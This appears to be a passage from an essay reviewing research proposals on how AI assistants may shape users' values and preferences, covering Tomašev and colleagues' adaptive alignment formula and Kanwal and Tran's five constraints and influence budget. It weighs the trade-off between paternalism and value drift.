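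Letting values outrank requests is somewhat paternalistic. The ideal would probably favour the Alice who wanted to eat healthily, even though she may have changed her mind for good reasons. The ideal also requires the assistant to avoid manipulation without defining it exactly, so it relies on Ammann's distinction. For narrow jobs such as buying groceries, Tan and colleagues accept that learning a simple reward function is often good enough.

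### Letting go, within limits

Recent proposals try to regulate how fast and how far an AI changes people. Tomašev and colleagues worry mainly about assistants that tie people to their past values. They also model a society whose norms respond to what its members value. If institutions follow public opinion at the same rate as people adapt to new circumstances, norms in the model change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. With assistants at the default settings, which tie people to their past values, norms change at a third of that speed.

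Their remedy, adaptive alignment, loosens the assistant's hold when a person has fallen behind her circumstances. The strength of its pull, α, falls faster the further behind she is, and otherwise drifts back towards a target. If the gap stays the same, the strength settles at:

α = target × κ / (κ + η × gap²)

Here η sets how strongly the assistant reacts to the gap, and κ sets how quickly it returns to normal. When η × gap² equals κ, the pull is half its usual strength. The assistant also has to update its picture of her more quickly during the change, or it will pull her back towards her old values once its pull returns to normal.

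In the model, the gap is the distance between her values and those that would best suit her circumstances, and the researchers specify it. A real assistant would have to estimate it, and most of the moral judgment would lie in that estimate. Adaptive alignment avoids freezing a person's values by assuming that society is moving in a good direction. If society turned cruel and she stayed kind, this measure would count her as having fallen behind, and the assistant would do less to preserve her values just when preserving them might have protected her.

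Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits on the path that a person's preferences take. The AI would still try to improve her well-being, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

- It doesn't increase the conflict between her immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- She would endorse the course of events when looking back on it.
- It changes her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with how they would have developed otherwise.
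- It doesn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less sure it is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

The conditions are stronger together. A converted Bob would endorse his conversion in retrospect, so the second condition on its own has the same weakness as the final-reward rule. But conspiracy theories would make his beliefs less accurate, and turning him into a different person in one step would exceed almost any limit on how fast he may change.

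The limit on influence is the most direct answer to depletion. Kanwal and Tran add up the difference the AI has made to a person's preferences at each step, and require the total to stay below a budget *B*. Suppose an app changes the woman's tastes by 0.1 in the first week and the change lasts. With a budget of 10, she reaches the limit after 100 weeks, even if the app does nothing more after the first week. The limit would catch small lasting harms, but a music teacher who gave her a lifelong love of Bach would exceed it in the same way.

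The difference is also between *expected* preferences. An app equally likely to make her obsessed with archery or sick of it could leave the expected value unchanged, and so appear to have no influence. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this.

The comparison also needs a baseline, and Kanwal and Tran accept that no single one works in every case. For an educational program, they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. They acknowledge that comparing it with no intervention works badly if a person's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, because limiting the AI's influence would then help preserve those harms. Someone has to decide when to make an exception. A designer who makes exceptions freely is being paternalistic, but without any exceptions the heavy drinker stays as she is. Kanwal and Tran call their conditions normative choices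 and haven't tested them on people.

They also argue that the requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence. A route planner that someone opens twice a week would need only a simple model of what she wants, while a companion she talks to every evening for years would need much stronger guarantees. To apply this, a company would first have to measure how much its system changes people, using a comparison group that doesn't use it.
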